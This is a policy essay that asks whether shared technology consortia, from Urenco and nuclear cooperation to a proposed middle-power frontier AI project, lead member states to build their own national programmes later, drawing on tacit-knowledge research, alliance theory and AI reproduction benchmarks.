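# Whether shared technology projects seed later national programmes, from Urenco to frontier AI

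## The question and the terms it needs

A **pooled project**, or consortium, is a technology programme that several states fund, staff and govern together. European states have pooled their efforts in particle physics, at CERN, and in uranium enrichment, through Urenco. Several policy writers now propose a pooled project for frontier AI, meaning AI at or near the best capability of the day. Their main argument is that no middle power can spare the money and computing power to train a frontier model alone, so a group of them should train one together and share the results. "Middle power" usually means a well-off state, such as France, Canada or Japan, that is neither America nor China.

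Advocates offer the pooled project to states as a substitute for building their own systems. But the project has to employ engineers, many of them from the member states, and after a few years those engineers will know how to build a frontier system and can go home. A state that lacked the people to build its own system when it joined may have them by the time it leaves, trained partly at the other members' expense.

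This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether pooled work leaves members able and willing to run their own national programmes. The second is whether the pool, even so, results in fewer national programmes than there would be without it. A pool could train one member that later leaves to start its own programme, yet keep three other states from starting theirs.

A **national programme** is an effort to build the technology under one state's control, whether or not the state runs it. A ministry that builds a model for its own use counts, and so does a **national champion**, a private firm that a state backs or treats as its own source of a strategic technology, as France does with the AI company Mistral. A **frontier lab** is an organisation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains models at or near the best capability of the day. Most national champions are not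 frontier labs.

### Why middle powers are discussing this in 2026

Governments worried about depending on foreign AI before anyone cut them off. According to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, American firms had nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power as of October 2025, while China had 15 per cent and Europe 5 per cent. The article says everyone else faces a dilemma, because countries that rely on foreign systems can lose access to them, while countries that hold back from AI grow weaker than those that don't. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, found in spring 2026 that such worries were already pushing more countries to develop their own AI.

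At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to keep every foreign national from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running. Howard (2026) confirmed the ban for Deutsche Welle two days later, in *Anthropic's Mythos, Fable blocked after US bans foreign use*. By 27 June the government had partly lifted the ban and was controlling which companies could have access, according to Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially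 lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. The government then lifted the ban fully, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. For most users, the interruption lasted nineteen days.

Anthropic and the government disagree about the reason for the export controls. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specifics, and that it understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Neither explanation involves America's allies, as Anton Leicht (2026) notes in *The Moonshot*. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace,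 argues that Washington had a domestic cybersecurity concern, chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available, and hardly considered their effects abroad.

Allied politicians were reacting to the precedent, as nineteen days without two models did little harm in itself. *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted in the Dominican Republic Post, notes that the order treated countries with defence pacts and intelligence-sharing agreements exactly as it treated everyone else. It also reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told a G7 meeting that week that the order was a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI and that the limits were a "bad thing". According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands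 began to call access to frontier models "critical infrastructure".

Leicht draws the strongest conclusion from the episode. If frontier systems bring a decisive advantage and the United States may withdraw them at any time, then a state needs a frontier system that it owns, and only a coalition could pay for one. Leicht also thinks the coalition will probably never form. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht expects a single state acting alone to fail because middle powers lack the concentrated talent and capital, the leaders use their models to help build the next ones, and a government that protects a weak domestic champion with buy-local rules leaves all its other industries with worse AI. Some governments have begun pooling their efforts anyway. In *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the Élysée announced on 2 December that seven European states were launching a joint research laboratory,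 the European Future AI Initiative.

A state needs a **motive** to start a national programme and the **ability** to succeed at it. The June cut-off gave governments a reason to want their own AI but did not help them build it. A pooled project affects both motive and ability. It weakens the motive because a member gains a share in a system that Washington cannot simply switch off, but it strengthens the ability because the member's people learn how to build such systems. Whether pooling leads to more or fewer national programmes depends on which effect is larger, and that cannot be worked out from first principles.

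### What engineers can carry home

**Leakage** is the use of know-how from a pooled project in a programme that the project does not control. The term covers both lawful and unlawful transfers, since an engineer who changes jobs without breaking a contract may leak as much know-how as a spy.

**Tacit knowledge** is skill and judgement that people learn by doing the work and that documents and code do not fully convey. For example, in a training run, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model to its data. When a run starts to go wrong, someone has to decide whether to go back to an earlier point, change a setting or wait. A manual can list these options, but an engineer who has worked through a dozen bad runs will choose the right one more often, and may be unable to explain how.

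Leicht believes that this kind of knowledge routinely moves with people. Researchers who switch between American frontier labs bring practices with them, so no lab keeps a secret for long. Leicht would therefore staff the pooled project largely with former lab employees, and calls this a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. But people could carry the European consortium's practices into a national programme in the same way.

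But know-how is only one of the things a programme needs, and the rest do not travel in anyone's head. Leicht's budget for a pooled project gives a rough idea of the proportions:

| What the project buys | Leicht's estimate over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips, and data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Rented computing until those data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
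| Staff: 7 founders, about 150 senior researchers, about 3,000 others | $65 billion |
| Existing AI firms in the member states | $25 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |
| Payments to soften political opposition | $80 billion |

The total is roughly $500 billion, about 13 per cent of it for staff. Leicht offers these figures only as order-of-magnitude guesses. The staff share of the budget also does not measure how important staff are, since a data centre is worth little without people who can use it.

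A member state's engineers could bring home everything they learned from the project and still have no national programme to work in, because they are of little use without a data centre. The state would have to find chips, which come through a single American company whose exports the US government can stop. It would also need coding agents, AI systems that write and run software and already do much of the daily work in frontier labs. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that researchers whom a European project had hired from American labs would be "a lot slower" without such agents, even if they had all the computing they wanted.

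**Model weights** are the numbers that training produces. They can be copied, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A member that left with a copy would have a working system immediately, but would not necessarily know how to train the next one. The copy would also soon be outdated, since Leicht estimates that a new frontier model helps its owner for about three months. Theft of weights and leakage of know-how can therefore happen separately.

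Members of a joint project can also share know-how without sharing data. According to the article on the OECD site, the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on methods that let national computing centres train a model jointly while each keeps its data at home. Such a scheme protects a member's data but does not stop the member's engineers from learning how the joint model works.

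### The member route and the outsider route

Know-how takes the **member route** when the staff of a participating state bring home what they have learned. Suppose the Netherlands belongs to a pooled AI project and sends an engineer, who spends four years on training runs and then returns to Eindhoven to lead training at a firm the Dutch government backs. Know-how takes the **outsider route** when it reaches a state that never joined, through an employee, a contractor or a supplier. For example, a technician from a non-member state might work for the company that maintains the project's computers, see how the engineers work, and later describe it to a programme in his own country.

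The best-known leak from a pooled project went to an outsider. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco under a treaty of 1970, and the metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took Urenco know-how to Pakistan, which was never a member. Pakistan's enrichment programme is useful evidence about contractors and security, but it is not an example of a member learning the technology and then going alone.

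Background checks and locked doors can make it harder for outsiders to obtain a project's know-how, but they do little about members, whose staff are entitled to be inside. A project can instead limit how much members see. In a **black box arrangement**, a partner may use the equipment but may not see how it works inside or how to make it. Most users of commercial AI already have this kind of access, as did every ordinary customer who lost Fable 5 on 12 June. They send a question to the company's servers and get an answer back, but the weights stay on the servers. A black box keeps know-how from spreading, but it leaves the partner dependent on whoever controls access. Middle powers are talking about pooled projects because they object to that dependence.

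Many members will want the know-how to spread. Brookings proposes that middle powers share the things that require scale, such as major training runs and some basic research on models, and that companies, universities and governments then build their own models and applications on the common base. The article on the OECD site counts CERN's large spillovers into computing as part of its success. On terms like these, members are paying partly for the skills their engineers bring home. Whether leakage is a failure therefore depends on the project's purpose. A new national programme defeats the purpose if states pool their efforts to keep the number of frontier systems small, but it may be what some of them wanted if they pool to catch up with the United States. Members of one project can easily differ on its purpose. Brookings observes that European governments already compete over who will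 host the computers and whose national champion will lead.

### The counterfactual test

Suppose a state belongs to a pooled project and, some years later, has a programme of its own. To judge whether the project produced the programme, we need the **counterfactual**: what would have happened to the national programme had the pooled project not existed. If the state would have built the same thing by the same date anyway, the pool had no effect, even if the programme employs many of the pool's former staff. If the pool brought the programme forward by five years, or turned a hopeless effort into a working one, that difference is its effect.

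It is especially risky here to conclude that a shared project led to a later national programme, because states join shared projects when they want the technology. The members of any such project are largely the states most likely to have tried on their own. A single shock can also push a state towards both a shared project and a national one. If France launched a state-backed frontier AI effort in 2030, a historian might trace it to the European laboratory of 2026, even though the alarm of June 2026 had prompted both. The timing in the Chatham House finding also matters, because it indicates that countries were turning to AI of their own before the cut-off.

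Counting only the national programmes that a shared project seeded would also be a mistake, because it would miss those the project absorbed or kept from starting. Programmes that never start are hard to count because they leave little trace. Under Leicht's plan, for example, the coalition would buy out roughly half of its members' existing AI sector and absorb teams from national champions, including Mistral.

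Suppose six states form a pool. Without it, three of them would have built national programmes. With it, two of those three settle for the shared system and the third builds its own programme anyway. A fourth state, which could never have managed alone, builds a programme with staff trained by the project. The pool has seeded one programme and prevented two, leaving two national programmes instead of three. An observer who saw only the outcome might well blame the pool for both programmes, though it was responsible for only one and had lowered the total.

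A state can leave a pool without going alone. Leicht worries most that a member will quit in return for an American offer, such as data-centre investment and an exemption from export controls. That state would take its people's know-how with it but might never start its own programme.

We cannot observe what a state would have done without the pool, so evidence on that question is always indirect. Dates help, since work that a state began before it joined cannot have started because of the pool. Careers help too, if they show that the people who ran a national programme first learned the relevant work in the project. It also matters whether the state could have found other teachers. At present a government with enough money can try to recruit from the American labs, so the former staff of a pooled project are less special than they look. Leicht expects that source to shrink as labs isolate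 their teams and AI agents make exchanges between researchers less necessary. If it does, people who have worked in a pooled project will be among the few available who have trained a frontier model, and it will be harder to argue that a member's national programme would have come about without them.

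## What theory predicts about joining and going alone

Researchers studied this problem in other technologies long before anyone proposed pooling frontier AI. Sociologists of science have asked how hard it is to build something without people who have built it before, and management scholars have studied firms that join a partnership to learn from it and then leave. Both groups give reasons to expect a pooled project to seed national programmes. Work on nuclear cooperation suggests the opposite, because joining can make a state less able to succeed alone or less inclined to try.

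### Know-how that stays with people

The philosopher Michael Polanyi drew attention to tacit knowledge in the 1950s. The sociologist Harry Collins later studied it in laboratories, most famously among physicists trying to build a new type of laser. If skill passes mainly from person to person, as Collins argues, competence should spread much more slowly than published papers do.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, later a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories and compared the histories of other countries' programmes. They contrasted tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can write down, store and copy. If explicit knowledge were enough, a state with the right documents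 and materials should be able to copy a weapon far faster than the first team invented it.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb, and Soviet designers set out to copy it. None of them had worked on the American project. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their research, reports that the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. The chief designer, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people to staff the design laboratory but eventually needed many times that number. He later wrote that his colleagues had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

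The Soviet delay had other causes. The country had to create a plutonium industry amid the ruins of the war, which would have taken years however much its scientists knew. Britain, whose scientists had worked inside the American project, also took longer to build its intended copy of the American bomb than the Americans had taken to build the original.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could draw on American industry from the time it opened in 1952. Its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had designed a weapon before, and the two laboratories got on badly. Livermore's first three tests failed or disappointed, and it had no success until March 1955. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs, and some of its failures came from trying something new.

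MacKenzie also gives evidence against the need for experienced people. The first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded, although most of those programmes had little personal contact with earlier ones. A latecomer also knows that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is, and can borrow skills from related industries. Some of the American designers who insisted that nothing could replace their judgement were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, so they had an interest in saying so. The safest reading is that experienced people save a programme time and false starts, but a determined state can manage without them. On that reading, a pooled AI project would mostly speed up national programmes, and would less often make possible one that could not otherwise have existed.

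Tacit knowledge can also be lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for, say, two generations, the skill might die with the people who had it, and their successors would have to reinvent much of it. When they wrote, the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that number was shrinking. A state that has sent engineers to a pooled project therefore keeps its advantage for only a limited time. In AI the advantage probably lasts no more than a few years, since someone who last trained a frontier model three years ago learned on methods and hardware that the leaders have since replaced.

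### Partners who learn and leave

Trained staff make it easier for a member to leave, and may also make the member more likely to do so. Management scholars use the term **learning race** for a partnership in which each side tries to absorb the other's skills first, because whoever finishes first no longer needs the partner. The idea owes much to *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances* (Hamel, 1991), a close study of nine international alliances. The study found that partners could use collaboration to learn each other's skills and so strengthen their position inside and outside the alliance, but that some were much better at learning than others.

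Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, distinguish common benefits, which partners earn by applying together what they have learned, from private benefits, which one partner earns by using the other's skills in its own separate business. They argue that the partners' race to learn from each other is fiercest when a partner's private benefits are large compared with its common ones. In a pooled AI project, the common benefit would be the shared model, and a member's main private benefit would be the ability to build its own.

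Kapmeier's *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances* turns this reasoning into a computer simulation of two firms doing joint research. In the simulation, a firm that wants only private benefits loses interest once it has learned enough, and its scientists stop sharing what they know. The other firm's scientists notice and do the same. Managers on both sides lose trust and call their people home. Kapmeier assembled these links from earlier research and did not measure them in a real alliance. He does cite a case in which an Indian firm withdrew much of its staff and money from an alliance with an American firm. The American firm withdrew a similar amount, and the alliance ended shortly afterwards.

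On this theory, members are least likely to leave a pool while it keeps producing things they can't get elsewhere. A project that trains a better model every few months is therefore harder to leave than one that trains a single model and then stops, which gives members good reason to take their engineers home.

A member can also do damage without leaving. In *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020) model two firms that decide whether to share knowledge and then bargain over the proceeds. They assume that the firms can't contract over how much to share or commit in advance to staying. In an invented example, suppose the joint product is worth 10 and the firms split equally whatever they gain by staying together. If neither could earn anything alone, each gets 5. Now suppose the first firm learns enough to earn 6 alone, while the second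 still could earn nothing. Staying together gains them only 4, so the first firm gets 6 + 2 = 8 and the second gets 2. If sharing its knowledge costs the second firm 3, it will refuse to share in the first place.

Managers at Nypro, a moulding company, resisted merging their engineering team with that of Vistakon, the contact-lens division of Johnson & Johnson. They feared that Vistakon would learn their trade secrets and then develop an alternative process or bargain harder over price. Governments could behave the same way, joining a pooled AI project but keeping their best researchers at home. The project would then train fewer people who could seed national programmes, but it would also build worse models.

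Arora and colleagues suggest that the stronger partner can prevent this by limiting its own ability to exploit what it learns. They report that Intel, Toyota and Cisco have set up internal barriers that seem to serve this purpose. In a pooled AI project, the member with the largest AI industry might agree to keep its returning staff from working for its national champion for some years. The other members would need a way to check that it did.

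Critics doubt that learning races are common. Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, argued that Khanna and colleagues relied on simple economic models and lost touch with how managers run alliances. Inkpen later added that nobody who expected to lose a race would enter it. Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999), in *‘Trojan horse’ or ‘Workhorse’?*, tracked Japanese joint ventures in the United States and found that the Japanese partners did not behave as though they had come to take their partners' skills and leave. Inkpen's point about expected losers is weaker for middle powers than for firms, because a state that expects to learn less than its partners may still join to escape its dependence on American AI.

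### Why joining might hold a state back

The simplest reason a joint project would discourage national ones is that it weakens the motive to build them. A finance ministry that pays its share of a joint frontier model will ask why it should pay again for a national one. The joint project also employs people a national programme would need. Europe has few researchers who could lead a large training run, and if the joint project hires many of them, national champions will find it harder to recruit.

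Membership probably weakens a state's motive to go alone while the pool works well, but the effect could fade as more people come home. Engineers and officials who have worked on a technology often want more of it, and may lobby for a national version. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, notes that political scientists have mostly studied nuclear bureaucracies as lobbies that want the lucrative job of building a weapon. Several hundred engineers returning from a pooled AI project could form a similar lobby.

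Division of labour is another obstacle. If French engineers prepare the training data, Dutch engineers run the computers and Canadian engineers test the finished model, each country learns only a third of the work. More than twenty British scientists worked in many parts of the Los Alamos laboratory, yet they still found large gaps in their knowledge when Britain had to work alone. A pool could widen such gaps by giving each country a fixed task, or narrow them by rotating its staff. But a state that has mastered a third of the work knows what it lacks and whom to hire, so it starts ahead of most newcomers.

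The third reason is that people who go abroad to learn may not come back. Many writers on nuclear proliferation have worried instead that they will return with what they learned. Alisa Carrigan, in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007), asks where aspiring nuclear states find their workforce, and Hymans cites her as a critic who treats even student exchanges and scientific conferences as a danger. Hymans replies that such contacts also give scientists a way out. He takes his categories from the economist Albert Hirschman, who held that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit), complain (voice) or put up with it (loyalty). International contacts make it easier for scientists to leave and safer for them to complain. They also give scientists more to give up by staying loyal to a secret weapons project, because a physicist who can't publish loses the reputation those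 contacts brought.

His test case is Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito, which received three research reactors and much training from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. A 1964 American estimate listed it among eleven countries that could make nuclear weapons or would soon be able to. If foreign help reliably builds up national programmes, it should have done so in Yugoslavia.

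During the 1950s, 440 Yugoslav scientists trained abroad. Most returned, but Hymans says that many of the best did not, and that colleagues resented some of those who did and kept them out of leading jobs. Of the seven men who had led the country's three main nuclear institutes in the programme's first decade, six had resigned by 1961, and four of those had emigrated. The seventh went in 1964. One founding director, Ivan Supek, stayed and spent years opposing the government's nuclear plans, deliberately using his fame abroad to make himself hard to remove. By 1968, a fifth of the scientific staff formally employed at Vinča, the largest institute, were working in other countries.

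Yugoslavia also belonged to a pooled project in the strict sense, as a founding member of CERN. In 1957 the theorist Vladimir Glaser left Zagreb for a permanent post there. When Yugoslavia withdrew in 1961, mainly over money, it also cited trouble getting its people to come home.

In 1974, a few weeks after India's first nuclear test, Tito ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Ivo Slaus, acting director of the Zagreb institute, thought the order was either megalomania or a bluff, and within a month he had left for a research post in Washington. The project made almost no progress before Tito died in 1980, and it ended in 1987.

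Hymans argues that bad management was the main cause of Yugoslavia's failure to build a bomb, and that foreign ties made it worse. He does not claim that the country would have succeeded without foreign help. Other historians put more weight on motive. Miljkovic, in a doctoral dissertation, finds that Yugoslavia had mastered the most sensitive technologies by the mid-1960s, and that security concerns mainly explain why it wanted nuclear weapons and later stopped pursuing them. The Wilson Center's *Yugoslavia’s Ambiguous Nuclear Policy in the 1960s and 1970s* likewise traces the first bomb effort to fear of a Soviet invasion, a threat that began to recede in the early 1950s. These accounts better explain why Tito's interest rose and fell, while Hymans better explains why so little happened when it returned in 1974. Money was also short then, and NTI's *Former Yugoslavia Nuclear Overview* gives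 unenthusiastic scientists and thin funding as the usual reasons for the failure.

Only part of this would carry over to AI. Hymans expects the drain to do most harm in small or badly run programmes, and he treats India as an exception because it had enough scientists to lose some and still benefit from the contacts. A pooled AI project might therefore do little harm to France but a good deal to Portugal, whose best engineers could settle near the project's headquarters or move on to California. The argument about reputation hardly applies, because an engineer who builds a national AI model can expect publicity and a good salary, unlike a physicist who disappeared from view into a secret bomb project.

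### A simple model

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a state needs besides the will to acquire nuclear weapons, including materials, specialists, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project. The same split between will and means gives a simple model of a national AI programme. Let *m* be the chance that a state tries to build its own frontier system within a fixed period, and *a* the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The chance of a successful national programme is then *m* × *a*. Joining a pool lowers *m* and raises *a*.

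The following numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity.

- Outside the pool: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- Inside a pool that lasts: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08
- After the pool breaks up and the motive returns: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

In this example, the pool doubles the state's ability but cuts its motive by more than half, so a national programme becomes slightly less likely while the pool lasts. If the pool breaks up, the state regains its old motive but keeps its new ability, and a national programme is twice as likely as if the state had never joined.

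Whether joining raises the overall chance depends on how likely a break-up is. Call that probability *b*. For a state that joins, the chance of a successful national programme is

(1 − *b*) × 0.08 + *b* × 0.20 = 0.08 + 0.12*b*

This exceeds 0.10, the figure for staying out, when 0.12*b* is greater than 0.02, so *b* must be greater than 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

Commercial partnerships break up more often than that. Well-known studies estimate that between one-third and two-thirds of international joint ventures eventually break up, according to Hennart, Kim and Zeng (1998), in *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes*. At those rates, joining would raise the chance in the example from 10 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent. But Hennart, Kim and Zeng think the meaning of the figures is unclear, partly because every foreign subsidiary, shared or not, faces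 ordinary business risks and may be sold. Governments also find it harder to leave a treaty than firms do to sell a stake.

The threshold is very sensitive to how much members learn from the pool. In the table, only *a* changes, for a state that has joined, and every other number is the same as before.

| Chance of success after joining, if the state tries | National programme if the pool lasts | National programme if it breaks up | Joining raises the overall chance if break-up is likelier than |
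|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the pool teaches nothing useful) | 0.04 | 0.10 | Never |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 4 in 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |

A black box arrangement would keep a member near the top row, while rotating its staff through every part of the work would move the member towards the bottom. If a country suffered the brain drain Hymans describes, the figure could fall below 0.2, and joining would then make a national programme less likely even if the pool collapsed.

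In the model, six identical states with the original numbers would produce an average of 0.6 successful national programmes without a pool, 0.48 with a pool that lasts and 1.2 after a break-up. If the chance of a break-up is one in six, the pool leaves the overall average at 0.6. It usually results in slightly fewer programmes, but occasionally in twice as many, all starting at about the same time.

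The model leaves out time. Members learn little from a pool that fails after one year and a great deal from one that fails after eight, but the example gives both the same *a*. The model also cannot represent a pool that only brings a national programme forward by five years, which is the effect the history of nuclear weapons suggests.

It also leaves out the decay of skill. Suppose the pool breaks up and the government takes several years to find the money for a national programme. If its engineers' advantage has worn off by then, *a* falls back to 0.2 and the chance of a successful programme to 0.10. In that case, joining could not have raised the chance, however likely the break-up was. A state's actions in the first year or two after a pool fails may matter more than how much its engineers learned there.

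The model also leaves out rivalry between members. One member's national programme may alarm the others into starting theirs, in which case the six states in the example would not decide independently. The model also ignores American pressure on a state that goes alone. Finally, *b* may depend on *a*. If the learning-race theorists are right, the more a pool teaches its members, the sooner one of them will leave.

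## Experiments on how far newcomers get without insiders

If good engineers can learn to build a frontier system from published papers and public code, staff returning from a shared project bring back little that their country lacked. Nobody has tested this for frontier AI. The closest evidence comes from newcomers who tried to design a nuclear weapon, copy a laser or reproduce AI research.

### A weapon design from published sources

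In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two young physicists with no weapons experience, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. The exercise became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' term for the next state that might get the bomb. Both men had recently finished their doctorates, as had Robert Selden, who joined them in March 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966. Livermore had planned for one year, but the part-time work took almost three. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the declassified records.

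The team could communicate with its supervising committee only in writing, because a facial expression might have given away an answer. It never built the device, and the laboratory judged the design on paper in a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told the team after its final briefing there that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Outsiders can't check that verdict, since the government still withholds the design and most of two reviewers' critique. According to the Nuclear Museum, some experts doubt the team's confidence in its success.

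Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. These three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they could use Livermore's computers and its library of unclassified reports. They also noted possible security leaks at the laboratory, so they may not have been fully isolated. And they did not have to produce the nuclear material. According to an appendix to their report, that would have been the main cost of a weapons programme and would have required its own plants and several hundred staff.

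### A laser that nobody built from the literature

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that it had kept secret for two years. Collins (*The TEA Set*, 1974) found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their scientists. The laser suited the study because it was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and either produced a beam or didn't.

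Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve such links between laboratories, and in four of them someone had moved between the two for a long period. Scientists twice tried to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times. If the same holds for AI, an engineer who has run training will bring home far more know-how than an official who has read every project report.

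In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not where to put them. People who worked from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory had seen the capacitor on a frame close to the electrode, and copied the frame.

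Visits did not always help, because the people who had built working lasers did not fully understand them. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Experienced staff can therefore bring home mistaken beliefs as well as skills.

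Collins warned that the case was not typical. The field was so new that scientists had learned few of the necessary skills as students, and he had chosen it partly because it suited his argument. Some authors had deliberately held back details, so the papers failed partly because of secrecy. An American university group set out to follow a later article that gave scale drawings and part numbers, but began by phoning its authors to check the measurements.

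### A paper design and a working device

The two studies set different tests, so they disagree less than they seem to about whether published sources are enough. The Livermore team had to produce a design that experts would find credible, while Collins's scientists had to build a working laser. Some of them built lasers that looked right but did nothing, and a drawing of one might well have satisfied a reviewer who didn't already know about the wire. If the Livermore team had gone on to build its weapon, it would have met similar problems, and nobody knows how long it would have taken to solve them.

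Another difference is that Dobson and Selden were not allowed to ask anyone for help, so they kept working from the literature for years, while a British laser scientist who got stuck could phone for help and had little reason to spend another year reading journals. The laser study therefore shows that contact with insiders was the usual way to succeed, but not that it was the only way. Collins himself accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with an improved version, and some states have built working centrifuges largely unaided.

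The time saved by contact varies widely. Collins thought one laser laboratory could have saved perhaps six months by talking to its neighbours. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) reports that Western laboratories took some twenty years, until 1999, to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. Collins attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

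### Reproducing AI research

None of the laser builders Collins studied managed to copy the laser from papers alone. AI research should be easier to copy, because so much of it is software. One researcher tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162, or 64 per cent, according to The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*.

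The best-known case began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek's staff had mostly trained in China. OpenAI had introduced such a model four months earlier without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek published its method and the model's weights, but not its training data or code. It had given the model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a project called TinyZero. The group used less than $30 of computing to train a small public model from Alibaba on a number puzzle, and the model learned to check and revise its own attempts.

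Hugging Face, a company that hosts public AI models, set out to rebuild the missing data and code. By May 2025 its Open R1 project had a small model that roughly matched one of DeepSeek's own small versions. But that model was trained on worked solutions generated by R1, so the newcomers still relied on the insiders' finished product.

These projects suggest that some of what insiders know is secret but not tacit. Once DeepSeek published its method, competent outsiders could use it within a week. An engineer returning from a pooled project might know several such secrets, each quick to explain and valuable until somebody published it. Confidentiality rules can at least forbid engineers to pass on these secrets, but can do little to stop them from using the judgement they have gained.

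### AI agents as newcomers

Since 2025 researchers have also asked AI agents to reproduce published research. An agent resembles a newcomer who has read almost everything but has never worked in the original laboratory. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tested whether agents could reproduce 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference without seeing the original code. The papers' authors helped to break them down into 8,316 small requirements, and an automated judge scored the results. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21 per cent of the available credit.

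OpenAI also hired people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning to attempt a few of the same papers. On three of them, the best of three attempts per paper averaged 41 per cent after 48 hours of work. These specialists had felt confident about the papers they worked on. They also had notes from the original authors on unclear points, a little of the help that Collins's scientists had got by telephone. But two days is a short time, and their scores might have kept rising.

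Scores for agents rose over the following year. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported 29 per cent on PaperBench for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 34 per cent for their own system, in which several agents keep shared records of what they have tried. They used a different judge from OpenAI's, so the rise from 21 per cent is approximate. Without the shared records, their system scored about 6 points lower. Experienced staff contribute partly by remembering what went wrong last time, and good records can evidently replace some of that memory.

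Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tried to recover three kinds of tacit knowledge, borrowed from Collins, with an AI agent. The agent searched the code of related papers for details that authors leave out because they assume readers know earlier work. It gained a kind of practical skill by running and correcting its own code, and used groups of similar projects to infer habits that a whole field shares. On 40 recent papers, its results fell short of the official code's by an average of 10 per cent. The approach depends on plenty of related code being public, which newcomers to frontier training do not have because the leading labs publish little of theirs.

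In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one main result from each of 100 papers from a 2025 conference. The best success rate was 41 per cent for papers released with code, data and weights, and 15 per cent for papers released without code. The groups contained different papers, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a member state would be much better placed if its engineers brought home the project's code rather than only its reports. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest agents of 2026 would probably have done better.

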